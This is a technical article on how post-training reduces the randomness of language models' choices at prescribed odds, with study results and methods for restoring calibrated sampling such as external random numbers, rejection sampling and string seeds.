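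To test whether earlier answers were responsible, Robinson gave the models nine completed health records and had them write a tenth. Each record contained a body mass index and the minutes a person spent sitting each day. He made two versions of the nine records, with the same values paired differently. Across Qwen's new records, the correlation between the two values was 0.96 when heavier people sat more in the nine records and −0.67 when they sat less. Only the pairing differed between the versions, so nothing else could have caused the change.

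Hiding the earlier answers made the correlations more accurate but the distributions of individual answers less accurate. A researcher who needs only the share of people giving each answer may do better with a batch. A researcher studying whether income predicts trust should use separate requests, but should still check the results against human data, because even those correlations were almost twice as strong as the real ones.

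## How does post-training change the randomness of a model's choices?

Post-training usually makes a model's choices less random. Base models spread their answers more widely than the assistants built from them and match most prescribed odds more closely. One likely reason is that when training rewards right answers, a model gets the highest reward by always giving the most likely answer. However, an assistant reportedly trained only on example replies also became less random, so rewards can't be the whole cause.

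### Why a reward for right answers favours maximising

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Suppose the training questions have two possible answers, A and B. A is right on 70% of them, and the model can't tell these questions from the other 30%, so it answers A with the same probability q every time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the expected reward is

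0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This rises linearly with q, so the best value is q = 1, but log loss is lowest at q = 0.7. Log loss is much higher for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one, whereas the reward is 0 for any wrong answer, whatever probability the model gave it.

When several answers are right, each gets the same reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that any split of the probability among the right answers is then equally good, including putting all of it on one. A model that always names 4 when asked for a composite number gets the same reward as one that names different composite numbers each time.

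### Adding a penalty for change

Most practical methods also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, with the average taken over the new model's answers. If the starting model answers A 70% of the time, the penalty is

penalty = b × [q ln(q/0.7) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.3)]

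The weight b sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero at q = 0.7. Training now maximises 0.3 + 0.4q minus the penalty. At the maximum, the slope is zero:

0.4 − b × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(0.7/0.3)] = 0

Solving for the odds of A gives

q/(1 − q) = (0.7/0.3) × exp(0.4/b)

The new odds are the starting odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the penalty weight and the 0.4 difference in average reward.

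| Penalty weight b | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 77.7% |
| 0.4 | 6.3 to 1 | 86.4% |
| 0.1 | 127 to 1 | 99.2% |
| 0.05 | 6,956 to 1 | 99.99% |

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves that, for any number of replies, the best probability for each is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/b). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that no other solution is equally good.

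*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, an option that starts with some probability never falls to exactly zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto one answer. This guarantee is weak in practice, since at b = 0.1 the model would give answer B only about once in 128 conversations. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the expected reward creates the pressure towards a single answer, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure.

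At b = 0.1, the reward adds 4 nats to the logit gap of 0.85, which multiplies it by 5.7. If the starting model is calibrated, the same calculation adds 2 nats to the gap for a 60/40 question, multiplying it by 5.9, and 8 nats to the gap for a 90/10 question, multiplying it by 4.6. These factors are similar, so the effect is close to that of lowering the temperature, which multiplies every gap by the same factor. This may be why using a single higher temperature largely restored calibration in the assistant that Kadavath and colleagues trained with human feedback.

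Training that rewards two answers equally leaves the odds between them unchanged, so a model that names 4 a hundred times as often as 88 before training will still do so afterwards. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that a weak penalty therefore tends to produce a concentrated distribution even when several answers earn the same reward. They attribute this to the objective, so a better training algorithm would not prevent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. It predicts, qualitatively, that training with a small b may then settle on a few right answers.

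When a prompt prescribes odds, no single reply is the right one, so the effect of post-training depends on how graders score the replies. Arabi and colleagues point out that standard rewards score each reply separately, whereas a distribution is a property of many replies. If a prompt prescribes 70% J and 30% F and both letters always earn the same reward, the formula leaves the model's odds unchanged. If graders instead approve of J in 60% of cases and F in 50%, this small preference multiplies the odds of J by 2.7 at b = 0.1. A model that started at exactly 70% J would then move to 86%. At b = 0.02, it would reach 99.7%.

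### Base and tuned models given the same odds

Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. They used the same five targets as in their tests of ten prompts on GPT-4o and made 200 separate calls for each target at a temperature of 1. The table shows the TV from the prescribed odds for three of the targets and the mean for all five.

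| Prescribed odds | Llama 3.1, base | Llama 3.1, tuned | Mistral, base | Mistral, tuned | Qwen2.5, base | Qwen2.5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Mean of all five | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

All three tuned models had a higher mean error than their base models, and a second run with a different random seed gave the same result. The tuned Qwen2.5 had almost no randomness left. On every target, its TV matched that of a model that always gives one of the most likely answers.

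Tuning did help Llama on the 70/30 choice, where its TV fell from 0.15 to 0.02. A perfect sampler would average about 0.03 with 200 calls, so this test cannot distinguish the tuned model from a perfect sampler on that choice. But the tuned model's TV on a fair coin was 0.41, because it gave the same face in 91% of calls. A model that had learned to follow odds would do well on both tasks, so the 70/30 result may be a coincidence, like Llama 4 Scout's close match on the same odds.

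The base models were not good samplers either. All three had a TV above 0.20 on both five-option targets with unequal odds. Their mean errors of 0.19 and 0.20 are about the same as the 0.18 a model would get by ignoring the odds and choosing evenly among the options. They did better than the even choice's 0.20 on the 70/30 target, but no better than its 0.30 on the 50/20/10/10/10 target. Much of their advantage over the tuned models therefore comes from spreading their answers widely, and only some of it from following the odds.

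Some of the difference between the base and tuned models could also come from the prompts. Jang and colleagues showed the base models three worked examples before each question, because base models often don't follow bare instructions. The tuned models saw only the instruction, in their usual chat format.

Tuning made Llama much worse at single choices but did not damage its ability to describe the odds. When each call asked for a list of 20 draws, the tuned model's mean total variation (TV) distance over the five targets was 0.06, slightly better than the base model's 0.08.

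### How the change builds up during post-training

Jang and colleagues could test OLMo 2, an open model family, after each stage of its post-training because a version from each one is public. The stages are supervised fine-tuning on example replies, DPO on pairs of replies, and reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) makes a similar comparison for Llama 3.1 with a post-training recipe called Tulu 3, which uses the same three kinds of training. In one test, the model played hide-and-seek. Each round, it chose one of seven hiding places, and an opponent that could read its probabilities searched the most likely one. A player who hides at random wins 86% of rounds against this opponent, and a completely predictable player wins none.

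| Training completed | OLMo 2, mean TV | Llama 3.1 8B, rounds won | Llama 3.1 70B, rounds won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | 40.9% | 53.1% |
| DPO | 0.411 | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.442 | 22.4% | 33.2% |

Each stage made the results worse. In all three models, most of the decline came from supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and reinforcement learning added little. For OLMo 2, TV rose by 0.085 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.090 after DPO and 0.031 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could still do more harm on its own, because here it acted on models that had already lost much of their randomness. Jang and colleagues note that the stages build on one another, so the results show where the error accumulates but not what each kind of training would do alone.

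Jang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder to check whether more training of any kind would have the same effect. Its developers trained the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens of ordinary text prediction, without instructions. Its mean TV was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the original base model and 0.540 for the tuned assistant, so the extra training by itself did not raise TV.

Another experiment varied the size of the post-training update. Jang and colleagues subtracted the base model's parameter values from the tuned model's, scaled the difference, and added it to the base values. A scaling factor of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the released tuned model, and 1.25 makes the update 25% larger. They did this for the supervised stage of OLMo 2's post-training and for all of Qwen2.5's.

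| Fraction of the update | OLMo 2, mean TV | Qwen2.5, mean TV | Qwen2.5, probability of its top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 | 0.85 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 | 0.95 |

The error grew with the size of the update, although the first quarter of the update had no effect on OLMo 2. Every version received the same prompt with three worked examples, so only the change in parameters can explain the result. In the earlier comparison, where the tuned model used its chat format, post-training raised Qwen2.5's error by 0.34. With identical prompts it raised the error by 0.26, so the difference in prompts accounts for roughly a quarter of the original gap.

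### Random digits and repeated games

The same contrast appears when models should choose evenly among many options. Gu and colleagues asked base and tuned models for a random digit and read the probabilities of the first output token. A perfect sampler would give each digit a 10% probability.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 8.2% | 10.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 10.5% | 13.5% | 8.2% | 10.5% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
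| OLMo 3 7B, base | 10.3% | 5.9% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 12.4% | 10.0% | 11.7% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, tuned | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 69.4% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 15.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The tuned models spread their choices among digits much less evenly than the base models. The total variation distance from an even spread is 0.12 for the Qwen3 base model and 0.77 for the tuned Qwen3-8B, which gave 66% to one digit and 31% to another. For OLMo 3, the distance is 0.11 for the base model and 0.65 for the tuned model.

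Post-training reversed OLMo 3's slight preference for 4 over 3. The base model gave 4 a slightly higher probability, but the tuned model made 3 about 16 times as likely as 4. A lower temperature would only have sharpened the preference for 4, and according to the penalised formula, a reward that treated all valid digits equally could not have reversed it either. Training must therefore have favoured 3 over 4, directly or as a side effect of learning other tasks. These figures cover only direct answers, without the reasoning that the tuned models normally do first.

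West and Potts collected 1,500 random integers between 0 and 10 from each of several versions of Llama 3.1. The numbers from all four tuned versions were much less evenly spread than the base model's, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the tuned versions strongly favoured 7. The base models also gave 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing preference.

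Raising the temperature did not remove the difference in the 8-billion-parameter models. The researchers raised each tuned version's temperature until its next token was at least as unpredictable as the base model's, but the tuned versions still spread their choices less evenly across the numbers. Much of the added randomness went to tokens that were not valid answers.

When asked for ten numbers in one reply, the base models most often produced three repeats, while every tuned version most often produced none. Ten independent draws from 11 numbers would contain about three repeats on average, and would contain none only about once in 650 sequences. Avoiding repeats evened out how often each number appeared overall, and at 70 billion parameters three of the four tuned models had more even totals than the base model. Post-training therefore seems to strengthen both the tendency to balance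 earlier choices and the preference for one answer in separate conversations.

Rock-paper-scissors gave a less one-sided result than hide-and-seek. The opponent again read the model's probabilities and played the move that would beat its most likely choice. A random player would win and lose equally often. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, so the opponent could exploit it too. Meta's tuned version won 17% and lost 67%. The version with only supervised fine-tuning came closest to the base model, winning 26% and losing 48%. All the tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models did not show this pattern.

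### What causes the loss of randomness?

Maximising a reward can explain why a model always gives its most likely answer, but much of the drop in randomness occurs before any reinforcement learning. The clearest case is Mistral's tuned model, which had a mean TV of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for the base model. Its public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning from human feedback. The supervised stages of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 also reduced randomness.

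Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, so the model learns to match how often different replies appear in its examples, which may contain too little variety. Having only one example reply per prompt can reduce randomness more. If the model can tell the prompts apart, it minimises the loss by making each example reply nearly certain, even where its writer could just as well have written another. Across thousands of such examples, the model may learn that an instruction calls for one particular reply.

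Some direct evidence suggests that a model's habits can come from its post-training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. That case concerns fiction, and nobody has shown the same link for coin flips or prescribed odds.

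Supervised training doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuned models can be either too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the dataset. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. In the OLMo 2 results, however, the supervised stage raised the error almost as much as DPO did. The studies measured different things, and variety in open-ended replies can change without a matching change in accuracy on prescribed odds. But together they suggest that the content of the training examples matters more than the use of log loss.

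Human preferences may explain the loss of variety at the DPO stage. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this loss to typicality bias, the tendency of people who rate replies to favour familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, which summarises this work, raters tend to prefer replies to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. More data or a more accurate model of the raters' preferences would not remove the bias, because the preferences themselves are biased.

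Suppose this bias adds a × ln(starting probability) to the reward raters give a reply for its quality. Under the penalised formula, training then raises the starting odds between two equally good replies to the power 1 + a/b. If a equals b, it squares the odds, as a temperature of 0.5 would. This could turn a base model's mild preference for 7 into a strong one, but it could not make OLMo 3 favour 3 over 4, because squaring the odds never changes which answer is more likely.

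West and Potts found a related pattern in a small study of 60 poems. People compared four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model and two tuned versions, rating originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks. Raters judged the base model's poem the most original on all four topics. However, overall preference correlated positively with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Training on such preferences would reward pleasant poems and give a model little reason to write unusual ones. The study does not show that the same preferences affect a choice between two letters.

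None of these explanations requires the training data to contain requests for random choices. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that because a network's logits change continuously with its input, a large gap between logits learned on one question will extend to similar questions, including some where the favoured answer is wrong. The certainty a model learns on maths problems could carry over to a coin flip in the same way, if the network represents both as questions that need one short answer. The paper's argument is about overconfidence on factual questions, and applying it to choices with prescribed odds is a conjecture.

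To separate these causes, researchers would have to train copies of one base model that differ in only one way, such as whether each prompt comes with one reply or many. Jang and colleagues did not do this. They also had no matching base models for the commercial assistants they tested, so their matched pairs have at most 8 billion parameters. West and Potts found the same direction of change at 70 billion parameters, but no one has measured the size of the effect in today's largest models.

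## What makes a model choose at the intended odds?

To choose at the intended odds, a model needs a random number and a rule that turns the number into an answer. Many recent models can apply such a rule but can't generate good random numbers, so the most accurate method takes the number from ordinary software. Other methods extract randomness from text the model writes, or train the model to compute the right probabilities.

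### A random number from outside

Foster repeated the two-letter task with a tool that returns a new random number between 0 and 1. A model told to choose J with probability 75% can request a number and answer J if the number is below 0.75. But the model could request up to four numbers per decision, use them in any way and name either letter.

The table shows the mean error over the nine prescribed probabilities, in percentage points.

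| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Perfect sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The perfect sampler's error is higher for the commercial models because they gave fewer replies at each probability. With the tool, all six models came about as close to the intended odds as sampling noise allows. Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron chose the less likely letter 663, 667 and 667 times in 3,840 decisions each, compared with an expected 666. A model that kept requesting numbers until one favoured the more likely letter would have chosen the less likely one far less often.

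These prompts stated the odds. In games, where a model has to work out its own odds, several models often left the tool unused.

### Why a code tool can repeat itself

Many chatbots can write and run short programs, which gives them access to a random number generator. The generator computes its numbers from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed always produces the same sequence. In Python, for example, the first number after the seed 42 is always 0.6394. If every conversation starts a fresh copy of Python with that seed, a model that answers J whenever the number is below 0.7 will answer J every time instead of 70% of the time, even though its code is correct.

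Gu and colleagues found this kind of failure when they let Gemini models run Python. The models wrote suitable code and set no seed, but their results still repeated. Gu and colleagues suspect that the sandbox, the isolated environment that runs the code, fixed the seed. It also kept no memory between calls, so the generator never moved on to its next number.

Results improved when the prompt included an instruction to seed the generator differently on each run, for example from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro did this reliably, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the necessary line of code. Calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers, so Gu and colleagues suggest a tool that stores the generator's state between calls. An operator can check for repeated seeds by asking for one random number in each of 20 fresh conversations and looking for duplicates.

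### Supplying a number or a seed in the prompt

An operator can also draw a random number in advance and include it in the prompt. In one example from Gu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B received the number 0.6394 and a list of seven colours. It divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, one for each colour, and answered purple because the number fell in the fifth part. To sample from a bell curve with mean −23 and standard deviation 1, it received the number 0.0250. About 2.5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean, so the model answered −24.96.

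This calculation involves no further random choice, but the model has to be large enough to do it. Gu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3:

| Parameters | Digits 0 to 9, p-value | Bell curve, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻²³² |
| 1.7 billion | 0.0002 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵ |
| 4 billion | 0.23 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 8 billion | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 billion | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 billion | 0.23 | 0.78 |

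The four largest models pass the test for digits at the usual threshold of 0.05. They have the same p-value, which is expected if they all converted the same supplied numbers correctly. A model needs about 8 billion parameters to pass the test for the bell curve. Qwen3-32B could also convert a number into one of four directions with probabilities of 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%.

In a harder variant, the model gets only a seed and the generator's code, and it works through the code in writing. For example, a toy generator might multiply the seed by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. A seed of 7 gives 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. Dividing 6 by 16 gives 0.375, which is below 0.7, so a model told to choose J 70% of the time should answer J.

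Gu and colleagues compared the models' results with the real program's output. For random digits, the two matched in 21.3% of cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 92.6% for Qwen3-4B, 97.5% for Qwen3-8B and 94.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The total variation distance between two procedures can't exceed the share of cases where their outputs differ, so Qwen3-8B's mistakes could add at most 0.025 to the error.

The models did worse on a bell curve, for which the program needs two random numbers. By the second number, the generator's state had become very large, and the models made mistakes when multiplying it. Gu and colleagues also consider the long calculation too much computation for a system that has to make many random choices. The seed still has to come from outside the model, because when the models picked their own seeds, they favoured some over others and the bias returned.

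If the operator knows the options and the odds, software can draw J or F and put the result in the prompt. Giving the model a number is more useful when the model first has to work out the options or the odds.

### Accepting or rejecting a proposed answer

Rejection sampling is a standard statistical method that turns draws from an easy distribution into draws from another one. A program proposes answers at the easy odds, and a second step discards some of them so that the rest have the intended odds. *Flipping Against All Odds* assigns the second step to a language model and calls the method verbalised rejection sampling. To choose 1 with probability 70% and 0 with probability 30%, it works as follows:

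1. A program flips a fair coin to propose 1 or 0.
2. A prompt gives the model the intended odds, the coin's odds and the proposed answer.
3. The model replies T to accept the proposal or F to reject it.
4. After a rejection, the program makes a new proposal and asks again.

If P is the intended probability of an answer and Q is the probability of proposing it, the model should accept the answer with probability

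A = P / (M × Q)

where M is the largest value of P/Q among the options. In this case M is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The model should accept every 1 and 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or 43%, of the 0s. Out of 1,000 proposals, it would accept about 500 ones and 214 zeros, and 500/714 is 70%. With perfect decisions, one answer takes M proposals on average, so the cost ranges from one call at even odds to nearly two at 99/1.

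The study tested 101 probabilities from 0% to 100% and collected 100 accepted answers for each. For Llama 3.1 70B, the mean TV across four ways of wording the odds fell from 0.196 with direct requests to 0.060. A perfect sampler would average about 0.03 with this many answers. TV also fell by more than half in most tests on the other three models, GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B.

The improvement is surprising, because accepting 43% of the zeros is itself a random choice at prescribed odds. Part of the explanation is that the coin supplies randomness even when the model supplies none. Suppose a model always accepts a zero when the acceptance probability is above 50% and always rejects it when the probability is below 50%. At intended odds of 60/40, it should accept 67% of the zeros, so it accepts them all and the answers split 50/50. That is 10 points from the target, while a model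 that always answers 1 is off by 40. At 70/30, it rejects every zero and does no better than the model that always answers 1. Averaged over all possible odds, its error is about 14 points, compared with 25 for always answering 1.

Rejection sampling also reduces the effect of errors when a model has some randomness of its own. At 70/30, if the model's acceptance rate for zeros is 10 points too high or too low, the final share of ones is only about 5 points off. *Flipping Against All Odds* derives when rejection sampling is guaranteed to do better than direct sampling with an error of the same size. With a fair coin, that guarantee holds for errors of up to 43 points at 70/30 but only about 5 points at 95/5.

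The wording of the task also helped. In one test, the proposed answer was always 1, so the coin added no randomness, and the prompts covered the full range of acceptance probabilities. The acceptance decisions had a mean TV of 0.117, between the results for direct requests and the full method. Better arithmetic does not explain the improvement, because Llama often left M out of the formula, and with an instruction to include it, the full method's error rose slightly, from 0.060 to 0.073.

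### Computing a choice from a random-looking string

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) proposes a method that needs no outside random number. The prompt tells the model to write a random string and then compute its choice from the string. Each character adds a little randomness because the sampler draws it by chance, and the calculation combines the randomness from all the characters. With greedy decoding, the model would write the same string every time, so the method would fail.

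One common calculation adds up the standard numerical codes that computers assign to characters and uses the last digit of the total. Suppose the model should choose J 70% of the time and F 30% of the time, and it writes "K7mP9xQ2". The codes are 75, 55, 109, 80, 57, 120, 81 and 50, which add up to 627. If last digits from 0 to 6 mean J and those from 7 to 9 mean F, the answer is F. Changing the final 2 to a 5 would raise the total to 630 and change the answer to J.

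This works even if some characters are more common than others. Suppose 70% of the characters a model writes have odd codes, and the model picks heads if the sum of the codes is odd. With one character, it picks heads 70% of the time. With two independent characters, the sum is odd when exactly one code is odd, which happens 42% of the time. With eight, the probability of heads is within 0.04 percentage points of 50%.

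Misaki and Akiba prove a general version. If the model divides the total by a prime number m and uses the remainder to choose among m equally likely options, the TV from even odds is at most

½ × √(m − 1) × (2d₁) × (2d₂) × … × (2dₙ)

Here dᵢ is the TV between the remainders of character i and an even spread. Each character with dᵢ below 0.5 lowers the bound, so longer strings help. The proof assumes that the characters are independent. Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for strings whose characters depend on earlier ones, but it requires a more thorough way of scrambling the string and assumes that the earlier characters never make the next one nearly certain.

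They measured the results by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. It is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. The table shows the results for unequal odds:

| Model | Two options, plain prompt | Two options, string | Nine options, plain prompt | Nine options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.111 | 0.004 | 0.297 | 0.045 |
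| GPT-4o | 0.117 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.034 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.086 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.019 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.110 | 0.002 | 0.261 | 0.011 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.138 | 0.018 |

GPT-4o scored 0.117 with the plain prompt, exactly the score of a model that always gives the likelier answer at odds of 70/30. If those were the odds, the string results would correspond to errors of roughly 5 points for DeepSeek-R1, 12 or 13 for GPT-4o and 15 for o4-mini-high. The method therefore removes most of the error, but some models remain much less accurate than Foster's models with the tool. Misaki and Akiba found that results improved as the models wrote longer reasoning.

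### Which characters do models write?

Strings can supply enough randomness only if the model writes many different ones. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked six models for random strings of 16 characters, collected 1,000 from each, and counted how often each of the 95 printable characters appeared.

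| Model | Different characters used, out of 95 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68 | 0.12 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 95 | 0.12 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 29 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 58 | 0.16 |
| Grok 4.20 | 82 | 0.20 |

All six models favoured some characters, such as #, @ and digits, and almost never wrote others. That alone need not make the method fail, because even a model that used only 29 characters could write about 2.5 × 10²³ different 16-character strings, and adding up the characters' codes would smooth out most of the imbalance.

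Repeated sequences of characters are more damaging. When Guo and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B to draw from an exponential distribution with a string seed, many of its strings began with the same eight characters, "K7mP9xQ2". A prefix that is always the same adds no randomness, so the choice depends entirely on the rest of the string. Separate conversations are still independent, but each draws from a narrow set of strings.

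### Comparing two strings

Guo and colleagues propose a method called Dual-Seed Comparison to cancel the character bias. In one reply, the model writes two strings, shuffles each one and compares their characters position by position. It records a 1 where the first string's character has the higher code and a 0 otherwise, then reads these digits as a binary number.

Suppose the shuffled strings are "m4z2" and "7QK#". The first string has the higher character code at positions one, three and four, so the binary digits are 1011, which is 11 in decimal. Four binary digits can represent 16 values, so the model divides 11 by 16 and gets 0.6875. If J has a prescribed probability of 70%, the model answers J because 0.6875 is below 0.7. The tests used strings of 16 characters, which give 65,536 possible values.

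The comparison removes bias by symmetry. If a model writes # far too often, it does so in both strings, so neither string is more likely to have the higher code. The exception is a tie, which always counts as 0:

P(digit is 1) = (1 − P(tie)) / 2

If all 95 characters were equally common, ties would occur about 1% of the time and each digit would have a 49.5% chance of being 1. If ties occurred 10% of the time, that chance would fall to 45%, which would make low numbers too common. Skipping tied positions would remove this error.

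Symmetry also requires the two strings to be independent, but the first string is in the model's context while it writes the second. The model might avoid characters it has just used, as models do when they balance earlier choices. Shuffling reduces patterns tied to particular positions, but the model does the shuffling itself and may not do it randomly.

Guo and colleagues tested five models on five continuous distributions, with 200 draws in each of five repeats. The table shows the mean Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for numbers that should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A perfect sampler would average about 0.06.

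| Model | Plain prompt | One string | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Using two strings gave the smallest distance in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single-string method, which Misaki and Akiba designed mainly for choosing among listed options. Claude Opus 4.6 still had distances between 0.12 and 0.22 on all five distributions, which a perfect sampler would rarely produce.

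Most of the remaining error came from the strings. In 20 of the 25 combinations, the arithmetic after the comparison step changed the distance by at most 0.02. When a program wrote the two strings instead, the error fell further.

The method also worked on a choice among listed options. Qwen3.5-9B wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions whose correct answers should have been spread evenly over A, B, C and D. With a plain prompt, 63.9% of the correct answers were C and 3.3% were A. With one string, the four letters' shares ranged from 14.9% to 37.6%. With a shorter version of the two-string method, they ranged from 24.1% to 26.2%, about what a perfect sampler would produce.

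Both string methods produce longer replies than a direct answer and rely on the model to do arithmetic correctly. Guo and colleagues warn against using their method for passwords, encryption keys or anything an attacker might try to predict.

### Rewarding answers that are too rare

The remaining approach changes the network itself. Arabi and colleagues use reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on how common an answer is. They start from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method in which the model generates a group of replies to the same prompt. GRPO makes replies with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

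When training a model to match prescribed odds, each answer needs its own reward. If the whole group is scored by its distance from those odds, every reply receives the same score, so subtracting the average leaves zero for all of them and the model learns nothing.

Let π(x) be the model's probability of answer x and q(x) the prescribed probability. Arabi and colleagues measure the error by the sum of squared differences:

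D = sum over all answers of (π(x) − q(x))²

The slope of D with respect to π(x) is 2(π(x) − q(x)). To reduce D, training should therefore reward answer x in proportion to 2(q(x) − π(x)), which is positive if the answer is too rare and negative if it is too common. The model's exact probability is usually unknown, so Arabi and colleagues estimate it from the other replies in the group:

reward = 2 × (q(x) − share of the other replies that give x)

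They call this the witness advantage. The share leaves out the reply being scored. Otherwise, every answer would look slightly too common, and correcting for that would push the model towards fewer answers. Arabi and colleagues prove that, before GRPO subtracts the average, the expected update moves the model in the direction that reduces D fastest.

Suppose a prompt prescribes heads 70% of the time and a group of ten replies contains nine heads and one tails. For each heads reply, eight of the other nine replies are heads, so the reward is 2 × (0.7 − 8/9), or −0.38. For the tails reply, none of the others is tails, so the reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0), or 0.60. The average reward over the ten replies is −0.28. GRPO subtracts this average, which leaves −0.10 for each heads reply and 0.88 for the tails reply, so training makes heads less likely and tails more likely.

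If all ten replies are heads, every reward is 2 × (0.7 − 1), or −0.60, and subtracting the average leaves zero, so the method can't teach a model that never gives the other answer. This is a problem for models like GPT-4o, whose gap of 14.75 nats means the rarer answer would appear about once in 2.5 million replies. Arabi and colleagues trained on groups of 64 replies, which would almost never include such an answer. The model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, started with much more varied answers.

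Subtracting the average also introduces a small bias towards fewer distinct answers. For groups of 64, it moves the best attainable result by a TV of at most 0.016.

The size of the reward matters as well as its sign. Arabi and colleagues tried a reward of +1 for every answer that was too rare and −1 for every answer that was too common. This worked about as well as the full reward on most targets but failed on Zipf distributions, which have a few common outcomes and many rare ones. The median TV on those ended at 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full reward. In a group of 64, an outcome with a prescribed probability of 0.1% counts as too rare whenever it is absent from the other 63 replies. The +1 reward therefore keeps making it more likely until its probability reaches about 1.1%.

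### What the trained model learned

Training on 80 distributions, including biased coins and several common distributions of whole numbers, took about one hour on one graphics processor. Outside the Zipf family, the median excess total variation distance fell from 0.477 to 0.101 on the training distributions and from 0.483 to 0.161 on the same kinds of distribution with new parameters.

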